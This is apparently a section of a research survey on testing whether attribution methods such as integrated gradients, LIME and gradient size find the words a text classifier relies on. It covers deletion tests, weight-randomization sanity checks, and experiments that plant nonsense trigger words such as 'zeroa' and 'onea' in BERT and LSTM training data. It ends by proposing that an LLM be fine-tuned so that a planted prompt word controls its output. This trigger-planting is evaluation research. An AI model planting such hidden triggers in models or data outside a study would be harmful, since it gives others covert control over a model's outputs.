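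They report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That makes training for deletion seem practical at this size. But their four interpretability metrics concern a separate part of the model, which routes its predictions through labelled concepts such as "sports". None of them measures whether a word's score predicts the effect of masking that word.

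During training, each position holds either a real token or the mask token, but integrated gradients also use blends of the two, such as an embedding halfway between "great" and the mask token. This also leaves a gap in Madsen and colleagues' argument for the baseline, that integrated gradients follow a path of states the model was trained on. Masking the word outright, as leave-one-out can, would avoid those blends.

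### Words planted in the training data

These remedies make deletion more informative, but they don't show which words a method should have found. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made these words known in advance by planting nonsense words that determine the label. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a summary of the study with the same title, give the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie". Its label is negative because "zeroa" comes before "onea", regardless of the other words. If the order were reversed, the label would be positive.

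Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single nonsense word gives the label. In the second, that word gives the label only if another special word is also present. The third is the ordered pair. They added the altered texts to datasets of short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, making each dataset 20 percent larger. For the two-word shortcuts, they also put one of the special words into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither word would be informative alone.

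They then verified that the models used the shortcuts. Every model was at least 99.7 percent accurate on test texts that all contained a shortcut. Models trained without the shortcuts were right 50 percent of the time, which is chance, so the other words couldn't have produced the high accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average for any combination of model and dataset.

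Precision here is the share of planted words among a method's top-ranked words, counting one top word for the single-word shortcut and two for the others. These figures are averages over the three datasets:

| Model and method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
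| BERT, gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| LSTM, size of the gradient | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Gradient size was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. Its precision on two-word shortcuts in the LSTM was about 0.5, often because it found one word and missed the other. Most methods found single words easily but often missed one word of a pair. Long texts were usually harder too. For the LSTM, gradient times input had a precision of 0.76 on the word-in-context shortcut in short reviews and 0.35 in long ones.

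Details of the calculation mattered as much as the choice of method. On short reviews with a single planted word, integrated gradients applied to BERT found the word 71 percent of the time with the mask token as the baseline and 29 percent with zero embeddings. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference. Averaging the gradient's components instead of measuring their overall size lowered BERT's precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. LIME generally did better when it replaced words than when it deleted them. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

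Feng and colleagues used gradient times input, which did badly here on BERT. That doesn't discredit their short fragments, because a poor ranking would tend to stop input reduction too early and leave longer fragments. Their SQuAD model was also a recurrent network, and on the LSTM, gradient times input found single planted words every time.

The success of the gradient's size is harder to reconcile with the deletion tests. In Zhou and Shah's experiments on RoBERTa, the gradient's size did worse than every method except random order. One possible reason is that it has no sign, so in an ordinary review its top words may include some that count against the label. A planted word outweighs everything else in the text, so a method can find it by picking the most influential word.

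### Scrambling the weights

We can also know that an explanation should change without knowing what it should be. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces a trained model's weights with random ones and compares the explanations before and after. For the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give new scores. If a method's scores stay the same when the weights are randomized, they can't be explaining what the model learned. The test can randomize all the weights at once, work through the layers cumulatively, or randomize one layer at a time.

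A related check is to train a model on random labels. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows that, for such a model, gradient times input still produced a heatmap with the outline of a handwritten 3. This is partly because the method multiplies by the input, so blank pixels with a value of zero always score zero. A reader would find that heatmap convincing even though the model had no valid reason to connect the shape with a label.

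By contrast, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomizing just the last layer of an image classifier reduced the correlation between the old and new integrated gradients rankings almost to zero.

The choice of images affects which methods pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and their heatmaps for a random model looked clearly different. If the picture had a single object on a plain background, a method could highlight that object for any model.

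The clearest failure on text so far came when Pham and colleagues tested the BERT replacement method with random final weights. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a method that assigned new random scores every time would also pass.

### From planted words to natural ones

A faithful heatmap of these classifiers has to highlight "zeroa", even though the word means nothing to a reader. But a method that finds it may not find the features that models learn from ordinary data. A planted word determines the label and has no other meaning or synonyms, while natural clues are usually weaker and overlap. Bastings and colleagues found that success with one word often didn't carry over even to two, so there is little reason to expect it to with a clue spread across a paragraph. They chose word-based shortcuts partly because a heatmap can display them. A rule based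 on grammar or on the overlap between two sentences would be hard to recognise from shading, even if the scores were accurate.

Some natural shortcuts resemble the planted ones. Filippova and Ebert mention film reviews that contain a rating such as "7 out of 10", which can be enough for a positive prediction even if the rest of the review is negative. A good result on ordered pairs is relevant to such reviews because the numbers matter only in combination. For other kinds of shortcut, Filippova and Ebert recommend repeating the whole procedure. The tester also knows what to look for, whereas a developer who doesn't already suspect ratings may overlook a shaded "7".

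A search of recent papers found no planted-word test on language models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is probably the "Unrelated sentence" experiment in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, although its known answer is only an assumption about what the models used.

Rezaee and colleagues say that evaluating attribution in open-ended generation is inherently ill-posed because there is no definite record of which inputs the model used. This is true of ordinary responses, but researchers could create a partial record by fine-tuning a model so that a nonsense word in the prompt determines one part of its response. They could then confirm that the model follows this rule and test whether attribution methods find the word.
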